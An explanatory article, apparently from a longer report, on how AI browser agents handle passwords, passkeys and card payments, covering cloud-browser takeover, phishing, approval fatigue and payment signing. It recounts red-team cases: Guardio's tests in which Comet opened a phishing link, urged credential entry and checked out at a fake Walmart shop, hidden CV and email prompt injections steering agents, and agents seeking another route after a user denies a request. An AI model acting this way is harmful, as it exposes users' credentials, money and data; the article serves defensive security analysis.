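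OpenAI says that credentials entered in the newer sign-in form go directly to the remote browser, where the model can't see them, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. A page the agent visits later therefore can't extract them, whereas it could if the user had pasted them into the chat.

The password still has to reach a computer that OpenAI runs, because the remote browser must submit it to the site. The user therefore trusts OpenAI to handle it as described.

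None of this protects against a lookalike site. If the customer fills in the form while the cloud browser is on a fake bank page, the browser submits the password to the attacker.

### The model that checks the destination

OpenAI has a second model check the destination for signs of phishing before the form appears. The user can then see the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before typing anything.

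A separate reviewer is useful because its job is narrower than the agent's, which is to finish a task. It may detect an odd address that the agent ignored. It can also assess a site where the user has no saved login, so a password manager would have no stored address to compare with the site's.

But the reviewer model still has to make a judgement, whereas a password manager compares addresses. The model could be wrong because the page looks right, the address is unfamiliar or the attacker has found wording that misleads it. If it approves the lookalike, OpenAI's published description includes no other safeguard that would block the password. The user can still refuse, but the strict test assumes that the user is fooled too.

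The reviewer would be much stronger if it had the service's official address. In CredLeakBench, most agents leaked less when they were given the official domain and told to check the site against it. OpenAI doesn't say whether its reviewer has this address, or how often it misses fake sites or blocks genuine ones. On its help page, OpenAI warns only that its safeguards against phishing and other risks don't eliminate every risk.

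The help page also describes the review only for sign-in requests that lead to the form. It doesn't say whether the same model checks the page before a manual takeover. If the model doesn't, an attacker could try to avoid the form, perhaps by putting a fake CAPTCHA in front of the login so that ChatGPT gets stuck and asks for help. The user probably wouldn't be suspicious, since genuine sites use CAPTCHAs too.

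OpenAI offers the form on "supported" sign-in pages, but its help page doesn't define "supported". If the term means a fixed list of genuine domains, the protection is stronger, because software could reject every lookalike without judging the page. But a well-made copy would qualify if "supported" only means that the form can handle the page's layout.

### Which address the password manager sees

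When the agent's browser runs on the user's own computer, domain matching still works during takeover. In Chrome, the user types into the same page the agent was using, and the password manager can read the page's address. The same should be true of the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app, which OpenAI says supports autofill, password management and extensions. If the customer takes over on the fake bank page, the manager won't offer the bank's password. The missing offer is a warning sign, but the customer can still type the password by hand.

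The remote browser in the data centre has https://bank.example open, while the customer's own browser has an OpenAI page open that displays the remote page. A password manager on the customer's computer ordinarily checks the local address, which is on OpenAI's domain, so it would withhold the bank password whether the remote page was genuine or fake.

The customer would then have to copy and paste the password from the manager on every remote login, so the manager's failure to fill it in would no longer be a sign that something was wrong.

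OpenAI's sign-in form may work differently. OpenAI says the cloud browser supports password managers, and APH Networks' *ChatGPT Work Now Logs Into Other Websites, Completes More Tasks Itself*, which reposts a PCMag report, describes a window asking which one to use. That leaves at least two possibilities:

1. The user searches the manager and picks a login, which the manager puts into OpenAI's form. The manager doesn't check the remote page, so a deceived customer can pick the bank login for a fake site.

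2. OpenAI's software reads the address from the remote browser and passes it to the manager, which offers only matching logins. The manager then has nothing to offer the fake site, provided that it refuses to let the user override the mismatch.

Neither the release notes nor the help page specifies which of these happens, or which address the manager receives. The first arrangement is little better than copying and pasting. The second could be a structural control, because ordinary software would supply the address and the agent's assessment of the page wouldn't matter.

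The same question applies to dots, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes as always-on agents with their own computers. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), dots have been able to sign in with saved logins since 2 December. Users can take these logins from 1Password, OpenAI's ChatGPT Password Manager or their phone's built-in manager. This is closer to agentic autofill than to takeover, since the user approves the login without having to type it.

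With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website address there and approves. Xcelcor doesn't report whether 1Password refuses to continue if the addresses don't match, as it does in the Claude integration. If the dots integration leaves the comparison to the user, a fooled user could approve the wrong site. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT Password Manager and no OpenAI instructions for using a phone's own manager.

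With dots, OpenAI still requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

A provider can restore domain matching by running the password manager inside the remote browser, as 1Password does with Browserbase. The extension then reads the address of the page that will receive the password. The ordinary ChatGPT cloud browser doesn't load extensions or saved passwords from the user's device, so the extension on the user's laptop can't check that address.

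### Whether a passkey can work there

A passkey has a similar problem with the two addresses, and the user can't get around it by copying and pasting. A cloud browser can't reach the passkey on the user's phone or laptop, and scanning a QR code shouldn't work when the phone is far from the machine running the browser.

The customer's own browser can't answer the bank's request for a passkey either, because the page it has open belongs to OpenAI. WebAuthn allows that page to request a passkey for bank.example only if the bank has listed OpenAI's domain as related.

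OpenAI's help page on the cloud browser mentions usernames, passwords, security codes and completing two-factor authentication, but not passkeys. OpenAI's documents therefore don't settle whether a passkey can work there, although the standard gives good reason to doubt that an ordinary passkey would work without special support.

If passkeys don't work during takeover in a cloud browser, people could go back to typing passwords, which are bearer secrets. A customer whose bank accepts both would choose the password because it lets the agent continue. A customer who had removed the password might even add it again.

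Google says that if the user's computer becomes unavailable while Gemini Spark is using Chrome, Spark might finish the task in a remote browser, which is separate from the local one and not a copy of it. A task could therefore start in a browser where the user's passkeys and password manager work normally, then reach a login in one where they don't. Google doesn't say how passkeys or password managers work when the user takes over the remote browser.

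### The resemblance to browser-in-the-middle phishing

Attackers can use remote browsers too. In browser-in-the-middle phishing, the victim types into a browser that is running on the attacker's machine:

1. The attacker opens the bank's real login page in a browser on their own server.

2. The victim follows a link to the attacker's site, which displays a live view of that browser.

3. The victim types a password and a one-time code. The attacker's server passes every keystroke to the real page.

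4. The bank accepts the login, and the session cookie stays in the attacker's browser.

This is a relay attack that needs no copy of the bank's page. The victim sees the genuine login page, including any message the bank displays after a mistyped password. The main clue is the attacker's web address in the victim's browser.

A legitimate takeover looks much like this on the user's screen. The user types a password into the bank's login page, which appears inside a page on another company's domain, and the session remains on that company's computer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the resulting cookie can open the account without the password or second factor, a risk that continues after the login. The difference is that in a legitimate takeover, the user chose OpenAI or Google and trusts the company to run the browser honestly.

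WebAuthn cannot account for a user's trust in a cloud-browser provider. A passkey stops browser-in-the-middle phishing because the victim's browser is on the wrong domain, and it hinders a cloud-browser takeover for the same reason. A feature that forwarded passkey requests for trusted providers would need a reliable way to exclude everyone else.

Takeover may also weaken a habit that protects people elsewhere. Banks tell customers to check the address bar before they type a password, but a customer using a cloud browser has to accept that their own address bar shows the browser provider's address instead of the bank's. They must read the remote page's address wherever the provider displays it. A malicious page might display a fake address bar, so the provider's display needs to be clearly separate from the page.

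An attacker could also imitate the takeover request. A message might claim that the user's assistant is waiting for them to log in to their bank, and include a link to take control. The link would open a browser-in-the-middle page on the attacker's domain, and the user would already expect to see a bank login at an address that isn't the bank's. Users can avoid this trick by opening the task from within the ChatGPT or Gemini app and ignoring links in messages.

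### The Model Context Protocol's rule for secrets

Software can also collect a secret outside the chat by sending the user to a page in their own browser. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, takes this approach. Its 25 November 2025 specification defines two kinds of "elicitation", its term for a tool server's request for information from the user.

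In form mode, the user answers in the AI application, which passes the answer to the server. The specification forbids servers from using this mode for sensitive information such as passwords and API keys. For these, servers must use URL mode, in which the application gives the user the address of a web page where they enter the secret. The secret then goes to the server without passing through the AI application or the model.

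The specification also requires the application to show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page. The application must then open the page so that neither the application nor the model can read the contents or what the user types. If the page opens in the user's normal browser, the password manager can compare the real address with the saved one and a passkey can work, whereas a cloud browser may lose these checks.

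The address that the user is asked to open may not be genuine. A malicious server can send a link to a lookalike page, and a deceived user can agree to open it and type a password there. A server can also ignore the ban on requesting passwords through an ordinary form, since the ban is only a rule about how servers should behave.

The specification covers another attack in which every page is genuine. An attacker starts connecting an account to their own session and sends the resulting link to a victim. When the victim signs in, the server attaches the victim's account to the attacker's session. To prevent this, the server must verify that the person who opens the link is the person who started the request. Neither a passkey nor domain matching would stop the attack, because the victim is signing in to the right site.

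These rules apply only to servers that communicate with an AI application through the protocol, so they don't cover websites that a browser agent visits, such as a bank's login page or an attacker's copy of it.

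## Is the person who takes over harder to deceive than the agent?

After a takeover, the customer has to decide whether the page on the screen really belongs to the bank. Agents often get this wrong, but people do too, especially when the address is the only clue. People are better at noticing that a login request makes no sense, but they need to know what led to the request, and the agent may have handled those steps out of their sight.

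### Reading an address

Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, tested how well people can read web addresses without seeing the page. They showed 19 or 20 addresses, as plain text, to each of 94 American adults and asked which site each address led to. Participants got 93% of the real addresses right but only 40% of the disguised ones. Many of the disguises, such as https://bofa.com.sign-in.info, resemble those in CredLeakBench.

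Only 16% of participants consistently looked for the host name, the part that software compares. The others often relied on a company's name or a word describing the site's purpose, and an attacker can put either almost anywhere in an address. Even so, 96% believed their own skills protected them well enough.

Participants in this study only had to read addresses, but on a real page many people never look at them. Reynolds and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 32% of participants looked at the address bar, and another in which changing how the browser highlights the address made no significant difference. In a small study of smartphone browsing, *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), no participant of any age identified the fake website. One participant reported looking for "HTTPS" but not usually examining the rest of the address, which would not expose a lookalike site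 with a valid certificate.

### Phishing tests at work

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent ten different simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees. Employees in four of the five groups saw training material whenever they clicked a phishing link, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

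Over eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least one phishing link. Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click a later phishing link, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. About 1.8% of recipients fell for each of two emails about a problem with their account or password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Employees seem wary of messages about their accounts, but an attacker can write about something else and ask for the password on the page the email links to.

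The trial counted clicks but not submitted passwords. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) reports both for simulations that Fortra, a security company, ran with 14 million recipients. The click rate was 5.42%, and the password submission rate was 1.99%. If both are shares of all recipients, about 37% of the people who clicked went on to submit a password.

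That last figure is the most relevant to takeover, because the agent has already clicked the link. It still isn't a direct estimate, because the people who clicked in Fortra's simulations had already believed the email, whereas an agent can also bring a sceptical user to the page.

Language models have made convincing emails cheaper to write. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university. For the emails personalised by a model, software searched the web for each person's email address, and the model turned the results into a profile and a tailored message, for about $0.03 each. Click rates were 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for those personalised by the model and 24.2% for those personalised by people. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model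 wrote them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier experiment with 101 participants, found a click rate of 54% for both AI-written emails and emails by human experts, and 12% for a control group. The newer study is much larger and probably a better guide to what an automated campaign would achieve across an organisation.

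### Troy Hunt and the password manager that stayed silent

Troy Hunt is a security specialist who founded and runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has appeared in a breach. In March 2025 an attacker stole his newsletter's mailing list, and the service now has an entry for the theft, titled *Troy Hunt's Mailchimp List Data Breach*.

In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, Hunt describes being phished while badly jet-lagged in London. An email that appeared to come from Mailchimp, his mailing service, led him to believe he could no longer send his newsletter. The link went to mailchimp-sso.com. His password manager, 1Password, did not fill in the login there, so he entered the password himself, followed by his one-time code. The page hung. Moments later he realised what he had done, logged in to the real site and changed the password, but the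 attacker's software had already exported about 16,000 records.

Domain matching worked here, since 1Password never released the password to the fake site. Hunt did that himself.

He says the missing autofill didn't stop him because it was "not unusual". Companies often have customers register on one domain and log in on another, so a password manager may not autofill on a genuine page. His example is the airline Qantas.

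Some invented numbers show how little a person can learn from that silence. Suppose one login page in 1,000 is fake and the manager never fills there, but it also fails to fill on 5% of genuine pages. Then

P(fake | no autofill) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

When a password manager doesn't fill in a password and the user types it anyway, the user is on the right site about 49 times out of 50. Each of those logins makes it easier to ignore the missing autofill next time. If the password manager showed a message that the page's address differs from the saved one, the user would at least know why nothing was filled in, though the message would appear on genuine pages too.

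Lack of knowledge wasn't the problem either. Hunt had recognised many similar emails before, and he had spent part of the previous day discussing with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how to promote passkeys. But Mailchimp didn't offer any phishing-resistant second factor.

He blames tiredness and habit. Mailchimp's sessions expire so quickly that he had to log in on every visit, so another login page didn't surprise him. An agent that regularly stops and asks its user to sign in could create the same habit.

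### When the agent has chosen the page

If the agent never has the password, a lookalike site can get it through a takeover only by deceiving the agent and then the person:

P(password lost) = P(agent accepts the page) × P(person enters the password | agent accepted it)

Suppose the agent accepts 30% of fake pages, and the person would also fall for 30% of them. If the two judge independently, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. If the person trusts the agent's choice, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time, and the takeover adds no protection against fake pages. The phishing studies above can't show how often people accept a fake page that an agent has already accepted, because their participants had no agent to trust.

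An August 2025 test by the security company Guardio, described in its *Scamlexity*, illustrates how an agent can affect that probability. Guardio posed as an investment manager at Wells Fargo and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days and that Google's Safe Browsing list had not yet flagged. Perplexity's Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking it. It then asked the user to enter their credentials on the fake login page and helped fill in the form.

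Guardio argues that Comet had "vouched for" the page. The user never saw the sender's address or the link, and arrived at a bank login on a trusted assistant's recommendation. Guardio sells protection against such scams, and it doesn't report how many times it ran the bank test. The test had no participants, so it can't show how many people would have typed their password.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people, though not with fake logins. Participants completed ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated. In one task, they acted as hiring managers, and a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour one candidate. Only 8.6% noticed something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some tasks because they paid attention to the agent's process and trusted what it produced.

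Li and colleagues suggest that people who delegate a task ask whether it is done rather than whether it is safe. That fits the Comet case well. However, a person about to type a bank password has a more obvious reason to be careful than someone reading an agent's summary of CVs, so the 8.6% that Li and colleagues report shouldn't be read as a detection rate for takeovers.

### Approving things all day

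A takeover is often one of many interruptions, because agents also ask before they send messages, buy things or open files. People get used to saying yes. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Someone who approves a short command to run a script may not know what the script contains.

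The best experiment on approvals is in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

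The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the people who were asked to approve every action. Most of the rules (114 of 140) were "ask", so people still had to decide later, and they then approved most of what they saw. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, people had personally approved 133.

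At four rules per person, 140 rules implies 35 people. Together they faced 245 unwanted actions and let about 60% through. The difference between the groups implies that people who had to approve each action still let through roughly 40%.

Fatigue doesn't fully explain these results, because the group with more prompts did better. The three designs differed in several ways, and 18 prompts in one sitting is far fewer than a person would see over months of use. But asking a person doesn't guarantee they will refuse an action they never requested.

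A login request may also lack the information needed to judge it, a weakness that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies in agent approvals generally. "Sign in to your bank" is reasonable if the user asked for a balance and suspicious if an email from a stranger led to the request, but the prompt may look identical in both cases.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request. On a fake site, the agent might retry the login or ask for help with a different step. Typing a password takes more effort than clicking "Allow". The extra effort might make some users stop and think, but others might paste the password into the chat to avoid being interrupted again.

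### What people know that the agent doesn't

People still have advantages over an agent. They know which bank they use, whether they have an account with the shop on the screen, and whether checking the weather should require a password. They may remember paying the bill that an email describes as overdue. They can also close the page and leave the task unfinished, or phone the bank.

User takeover should help most against popups like those in LoginTrap, because the person knows that the task didn't call for a login, but it should help much less in the directed cases of CredLeakBench, where the user asked the agent to sign in.

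Workplace tests also suggest that many people are alert to phishing. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated phishing email to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, and 16.81% reported it while 7.22% clicked. A report can help an organisation warn everyone else, whereas an agent that declines a fake login may tell only its own user.

The difference between these click rates and the agents' leak rates doesn't show that people are much safer, because many employees in a workplace test ignore the email or never open it, and an agent told to sign in has no such option. Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025), in *URL Inspection Tasks*, put people in a situation more like the agent's. Participants played an office worker with 15 minutes to deal with a mailbox, following the links in genuine emails and reporting suspicious ones. With no special protection, 74% of the phishing attempts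 succeeded.

That rate is probably too high for real life, because the participants were told to work through the mailbox and had no money or accounts at stake. Takeover resembles both kinds of test, because the account is real but the person also has a task to finish and has arrived at a page that demands a login. On present evidence, people are probably harder to fool than agents about whether a login makes sense, but there is little reason to think the same is true of an address.

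### Prompts that make people look

Lain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt could help people check a web address. In their experiment, 2,673 participants from the United States, Germany and Japan saw one of several screens after they clicked a link in an email and before the page opened.

| What the person had to do before the page opened | Phishing attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
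| Look at the address again and confirm | 57% |
| Drag pieces of the address back into place | 61% |
| Pick out, highlight or retype the domain | 35% |

The last row combines three tasks that a person could get wrong. For example, someone who believed that a link led to example.com might highlight those words inside a longer address, and the software would then warn them that the link went elsewhere. The dragging task also kept people busy, but it had only one possible solution, so it couldn't reveal a misunderstanding. It did slightly worse than showing the address again.

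The three tasks worked especially well against misspelled domains, where phishing success fell from 79% to 17%. They added 7 to 10 seconds, annoyed people somewhat and sometimes raised false alarms. Lain and colleagues recommend using them only occasionally, so that people don't start solving them automatically.

OpenAI's sign-in form for its cloud browser is closest to the prompt in the second row of the table, since it displays the address and leaves the user to check it. A stricter form could ask the user to type the bank's domain, then compare it with the address of the page in the remote browser. A user who typed bank.example while the browser was at bank.example.login-check.example would get a warning.

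This would still depend on the customer knowing the right domain. Someone who isn't sure whether the bank uses bank.example or bank-login.example might copy whatever the page displays. The warning would also have to be hard to dismiss, since participants in Lain and colleagues' experiment could continue after a mistake by confirming that they wanted to.

Extra information can also backfire. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because a system that displays warnings seems open about its risks. Warnings helped when they interrupted the task and made the problem easy to check. This suggests that a short comparison of two addresses would work better during a takeover than a general reminder to beware of phishing.

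Prompts can also let people approve an action within stated limits, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that does this, ConLeash. Participants chose limited permissions in 46.3% of cases, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompt. The tasks involved files, commands and messages. A password is harder to limit this way because the site that receives it can use it for anything the account allows.

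None of these experiments tested a login prompt that shows how the agent reached the page. In the Comet case, such a prompt could have shown that the link came from an email sent from a ProtonMail address and that the user had never signed in at this domain. The browser would have to take these facts from its own records, because an agent that believed the email might describe it as a message from the bank. Users could then compare the facts with what they know about their own affairs, which is hard to do from the page's address alone.

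## Why are card numbers harder to protect than passwords?

A bank password has one rightful recipient, so software can store the bank's domain and check it. That check doesn't work for a card number, which is meant for any merchant the cardholder decides to pay, including one that opened last week. People checking the address themselves have the same problem. They can, at least in principle, compare the address on the screen with their bank's when signing in, but they have nothing to compare it with when shopping on a site they have never used.

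A card number, together with its expiry date and security code, is also a bearer secret.

### One purchase at an unfamiliar shop

Suppose the customer asks an agent to find hiking boots in a rare size, and the agent finds them at https://boots.example. The shop is fake and exists to collect card numbers. It doesn't imitate anyone, and it has a valid certificate for its own domain.

A stored card isn't tied to a particular website, so the customer's password manager has no domain to match and offers the card on any checkout form. It could offer the card only at shops the customer has paid before, but it would then also withhold the card on the first purchase from every genuine shop, and customers would soon learn to override the restriction.

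In a takeover, the agent pauses and the customer types the card number. The number never reaches the model, but boots.example still receives it, because the customer meant to send it there. Asking the customer to type the shop's domain first wouldn't help, since they would type boots.example and it would match the page's address.

A passkey doesn't help either. The shop can invite the customer to create an account with one, the browser will bind it to boots.example, and later logins will work. Those logins prove to the shop that the same customer has come back, but they give the customer no evidence that the shop has any boots to sell.

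All three controls therefore fail the strict test here. A fake copy of a well-known shop is slightly easier to defend against. If the customer asks for something from Walmart, software could check that the site is on Walmart's domain, but ordinary card autofill doesn't.

### Autofill and the fake Walmart

A browser identifies card fields from the page's code, where developers can label them with standard names such as "cc-number". It can then offer a saved card on a site the user has never visited. Some browsers ask for the security code or a device unlock before filling the form. This check helps if someone else is using the computer, but a deceived cardholder will pass it.

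In the same series of tests as the fake Wells Fargo login, Guardio tested an agent that could use this feature. It built a fake Walmart shop with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI website builder. Safe Browsing was active in Comet but did not block the site. With the shop open, the testers told Comet, "Buy me an Apple Watch." Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in the address and card saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking for confirmation, despite many clues that the site wasn't Walmart's.

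Comet didn't give card details to the fake shop in every run. Sometimes it refused, and sometimes it paused and asked the user to check out by hand. Guardio gives no counts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Comet stopped only occasionally, while iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes a separate iTnews test in which Comet filled a cart but would not check out with payment details. Comet clearly could give card details to a fake shop in 2025, but nobody has published a reliable rate.

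A shop is supposed to ask for a card, which may explain why the models in ScamWorld did worse with payments than with passwords.

### Pausing at the checkout

Operator asked users to take over to enter payment details as well as logins. OpenAI also wanted the agent to ask for approval before submitting an order, so a user might have to step in twice during one purchase.

Parker writes that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before completing a purchase or payment. It then either gets the user's permission or asks the user to finish the step. In Parker's illustration, the agent puts T-shirts in a cart, stops at the payment page and shows a button that lets the user take over.

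Chrome may not catch every payment. It can check banking sites against a fixed list, but no list could cover every shop. Parker compares the payment check to Chrome's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy Google is still improving. Chrome's separate checking model can also veto actions that don't serve the user's goal, but buying boots does serve that goal, so the model may not block a purchase from boots.example.

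The same problem limits how much the customer can help. A request for a card makes sense to them too, because they asked for boots and the page sells boots. They might notice that the price is too low or look for reviews of the shop, but otherwise they will approve the payment.

### Signing the payee and the amount

Software can't tell which shops should get a card number, so payment companies have tried to make the number less useful by itself, for example by having the customer sign each payment.

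W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is a draft standard that adapts passkeys for this purpose. A purchase works like this:

1. The customer has already created a passkey with the bank, and the bank has allowed other sites to request it for payments.

2. At the checkout, the customer enters the card details. The shop contacts the bank, which sends back a random challenge and the identifiers of the customer's passkeys.

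3. The shop's page passes these to the browser, along with the payee's name or origin, the amount and a description of the card.

4. The browser displays the payment details in its own window, which scripts on the page cannot bypass. The customer agrees and unlocks the authenticator.

5. The authenticator signs much as it would for a login, but the client data now includes the payee, the amount and the card. The browser also adds the origin of the page in the address bar, which the shop can't choose.

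6. The shop forwards the result to the bank, which compares every signed detail with the payment it has been asked to authorise.

This design removes the check that stops a lookalike site from using a bank's passkey. The browser no longer compares the RP ID with the page's domain, because the shop and the bank are on different domains. In an attack W3C describes, a fake shop could get the customer to approve a payment, then submit the signature to the bank's login page. A bank that verified only the signature would let the attacker in. The signed data is labelled "payment.get", though, so a bank that follows the standard will reject it as a login. W3C also suggests that banks keep payment passkeys separate from login passkeys.

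The signature does stop a shop from lying about the price. If the shop shows the customer $1 but asks the bank for $100, the signed amount is still $1, so the bank can detect the difference and refuse.

It can't stop a shop that shows its real name and price but never sends the boots. If boots.example displays its own name and the real price of $80, the customer approves exactly what the bank sees. The signature is valid, but it proves only that the holder of the passkey agreed to pay boots.example $80.

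The shop also has the card number from step 2. It can't reuse the signature for another payment, but it can try the number with merchants and banks that don't require a signature.

### When an agent does the shopping

Signing gets harder when the customer shops through an agent's own app, a problem discussed at the April meeting of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026). The merchant's site is normally the page in the address bar, but in the agent's app the customer might see only the agent. John Bradley of Yubico, which makes security keys, pointed out that the agent "could lie about what merchant it's getting an authorization for". One suggestion was to have the customer's signature cover the merchant, the agent and the amount together. The existing design works unchanged if the agent sends the customer to the merchant's page in a browser.

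Nick Telford-Reed, another participant, said EU rules already require customers to have explicit information about the merchant and amount when they authenticate a payment. He therefore thinks an agent that pays entirely on its own can't comply.

The standard also has a test mode called "autoAccept", in which the browser acts as if the user had seen and accepted the payment. An agent that could turn it on and use a virtual authenticator could sign purchases that nobody had seen. W3C tells browsers to check that they are running an automated test before allowing this mode.

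### Where signed payments are available

Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support for Secure Payment Confirmation in Chrome and Edge, but not in Firefox or Safari. At the August meeting of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026), Stephen McGruer of Google said its use was "mostly for pilots". It works with only one authenticator per platform, and Google is looking at ways to include password managers.

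The payment company Stripe has tested it with Wise, a money-transfer company, since 2022. Cip Blujdea of Stripe reported the results in W3C's *Web Payments WG* minutes (2025). In the pilot, 7% more customers completed their purchases than with texted codes, but the gain shrank to 1% at larger scale. Fraud was only slightly lower than on similar payments, which disappointed Stripe. Blujdea suspects that some customers dispute purchases they really made, and that some fraudsters may have registered their own passkeys for other people's cards, neither of which a signature prevents.

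A simpler form of payment passkey is more widespread. According to the same minutes, Mastercard enabled it at over 1,000 merchants in 2025. The customer proves their identity once, links a card to a passkey and approves later payments with that passkey. With ordinary WebAuthn, the passkey signs the amount and payee only if the bank or card network includes them in the challenge, and the browser doesn't have to display them. Mastercard is also working on Secure Payment Confirmation.

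### A card number that works at one shop

A network token is a substitute for the card number. EMVCo (2024), the standards body of the major card networks, explains that a token can be limited to one device, one merchant or one kind of use.

Tying a card token to one merchant is the closest card equivalent to tying a passkey to a website's origin. The check happens when the merchant requests payment. Merchant Advisory Group's *Network Tokens, What Are They Good For?* (2025) lists the fields that can enforce the limit, including the merchant's identifier and a cryptogram, a code that is different for every transaction. If a thief copies the token from one shop and tries to spend it at another, validation fails.

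Visa had already issued more than 10 billion tokens, more than the number of physical Visa cards in circulation (Visa, 2024). Tokens mainly protect cards that genuine shops have on file. At an ordinary checkout, the customer still types the real number, which a fake shop can keep.

The protection is stronger if the agent never has the real card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay is meant to let agents pay with tokenised credentials instead. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that U.S. Bank and Citibank cardholders could use it, with other US banks to follow in November 2025 and a global rollout in early 2026. Mastercard's *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* says that all its European card issuers are now enabled "at a network level", though this doesn't mean that every shop accepts it. Payment Expert (2026) reports that Visa is working with OpenAI on agent payments.

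An agent that has only a token can't give away the card number, however convincing the page is. The customer would also have to keep the card out of the browser's autofill, because Comet found it there.

The three arrangements leave a fake shop with different things to spend:

| What the fake shop gets | The payment the customer approved | Payments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Card number, expiry date and security code | Can go through | Possible wherever the bank asks for nothing more |
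| The same details and a signed confirmation | Can go through | Possible wherever the bank doesn't ask for a new signature |
| Only a token tied to that shop | Can go through if the network accepts the shop as a merchant | Validation fails |

All three entries in the middle column are the same problem. Tokens and signatures limit what a thief can do next, but the customer can still lose the $80.

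### Identity numbers and addresses

Identity data has even less protection. A bank can decline a suspicious card payment, refund it or issue a new card, but a person can't replace their date of birth and may find it very hard to change a national identity number.

Some fake logins in CredLeakBench led to a second page that asked for further "verification". Ahmed and colleagues found that agents completed this page after submitting the login, exposing identity and financial details along with the password. The vault also held medical identifiers and personal details, so a single mistake about a site could expose much more than one account.

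In CredLeakBench, each record belongs to one fictional service, so the sites that may receive it are known. Outside the test, an employer, a landlord, an insurer and an airline may all legitimately ask for the same identity number, often only once. A password manager can't tell from the number whether a site asking for it is genuine.

A password manager that didn't fill in the fake login might stop the agent before it reached the second page. But the attacker could skip the login and start with the identity form, perhaps presented as an application for a flat or a job. A passkey wouldn't help there either, because the form doesn't require one.

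Data such as a delivery address also has no equivalent of the card network, which can check a merchant's identifier before any money moves. An attacker who receives the form has the data. A token can't easily replace a delivery address, because a courier has to be able to read the address.

Users can keep identity records out of the agent's prompt, files and autofill, so the agent has none to submit. When a form requires an identity number, the user has to type it and decide whether the recipient, such as a landlord they have never met, is real.

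## What can an attacker still take after a genuine sign-in?

Suppose the agent opens the real https://bank.example, the customer approves the login with a passkey, and no secret reaches an attacker. The bank then returns a session cookie and accepts requests from that browser without asking for the passkey again until the session ends. An attacker who can steer the agent during the session can make requests to the bank without phishing anyone.

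### How an attacker uses an open session

When an agent works in the customer's own browser, its requests carry the customer's cookies, so the bank can't tell whether the customer or the agent clicked. The agent can read the balance and, unless the bank asks for further verification, send money.

Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin normally can't read pages from another, so a shop's script in one tab can't read a bank statement in the next. Browsers reinforce this with site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes.

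An agent has to work across sites to be useful. A customer might ask it to find a bill in their email and pay it at the bank. If one of the emails contains a prompt injection, the agent can follow the attacker's instructions at the bank and leak data from there. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues) traces new security problems in agentic browsers to this need to work across sites.

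In cross-site request forgery, an older and similar attack, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookies. Many sites now reject such requests unless they include a token that only the site's own pages contain. The token doesn't block an agent's requests, because the agent sends them from the site's own pages, which include the token.

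Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks of this kind on several browsers, which it doesn't name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. An injection alone could only make the agent tell the user something false. The attacks became much worse when the agent could also read signed-in sites and make web requests. In one test, the user asked for a summary, and the agent fetched a name from an unrelated site where the user was signed in and sent it out. In another, a direct message on Instagram made the agent collect the names of the user's contacts.

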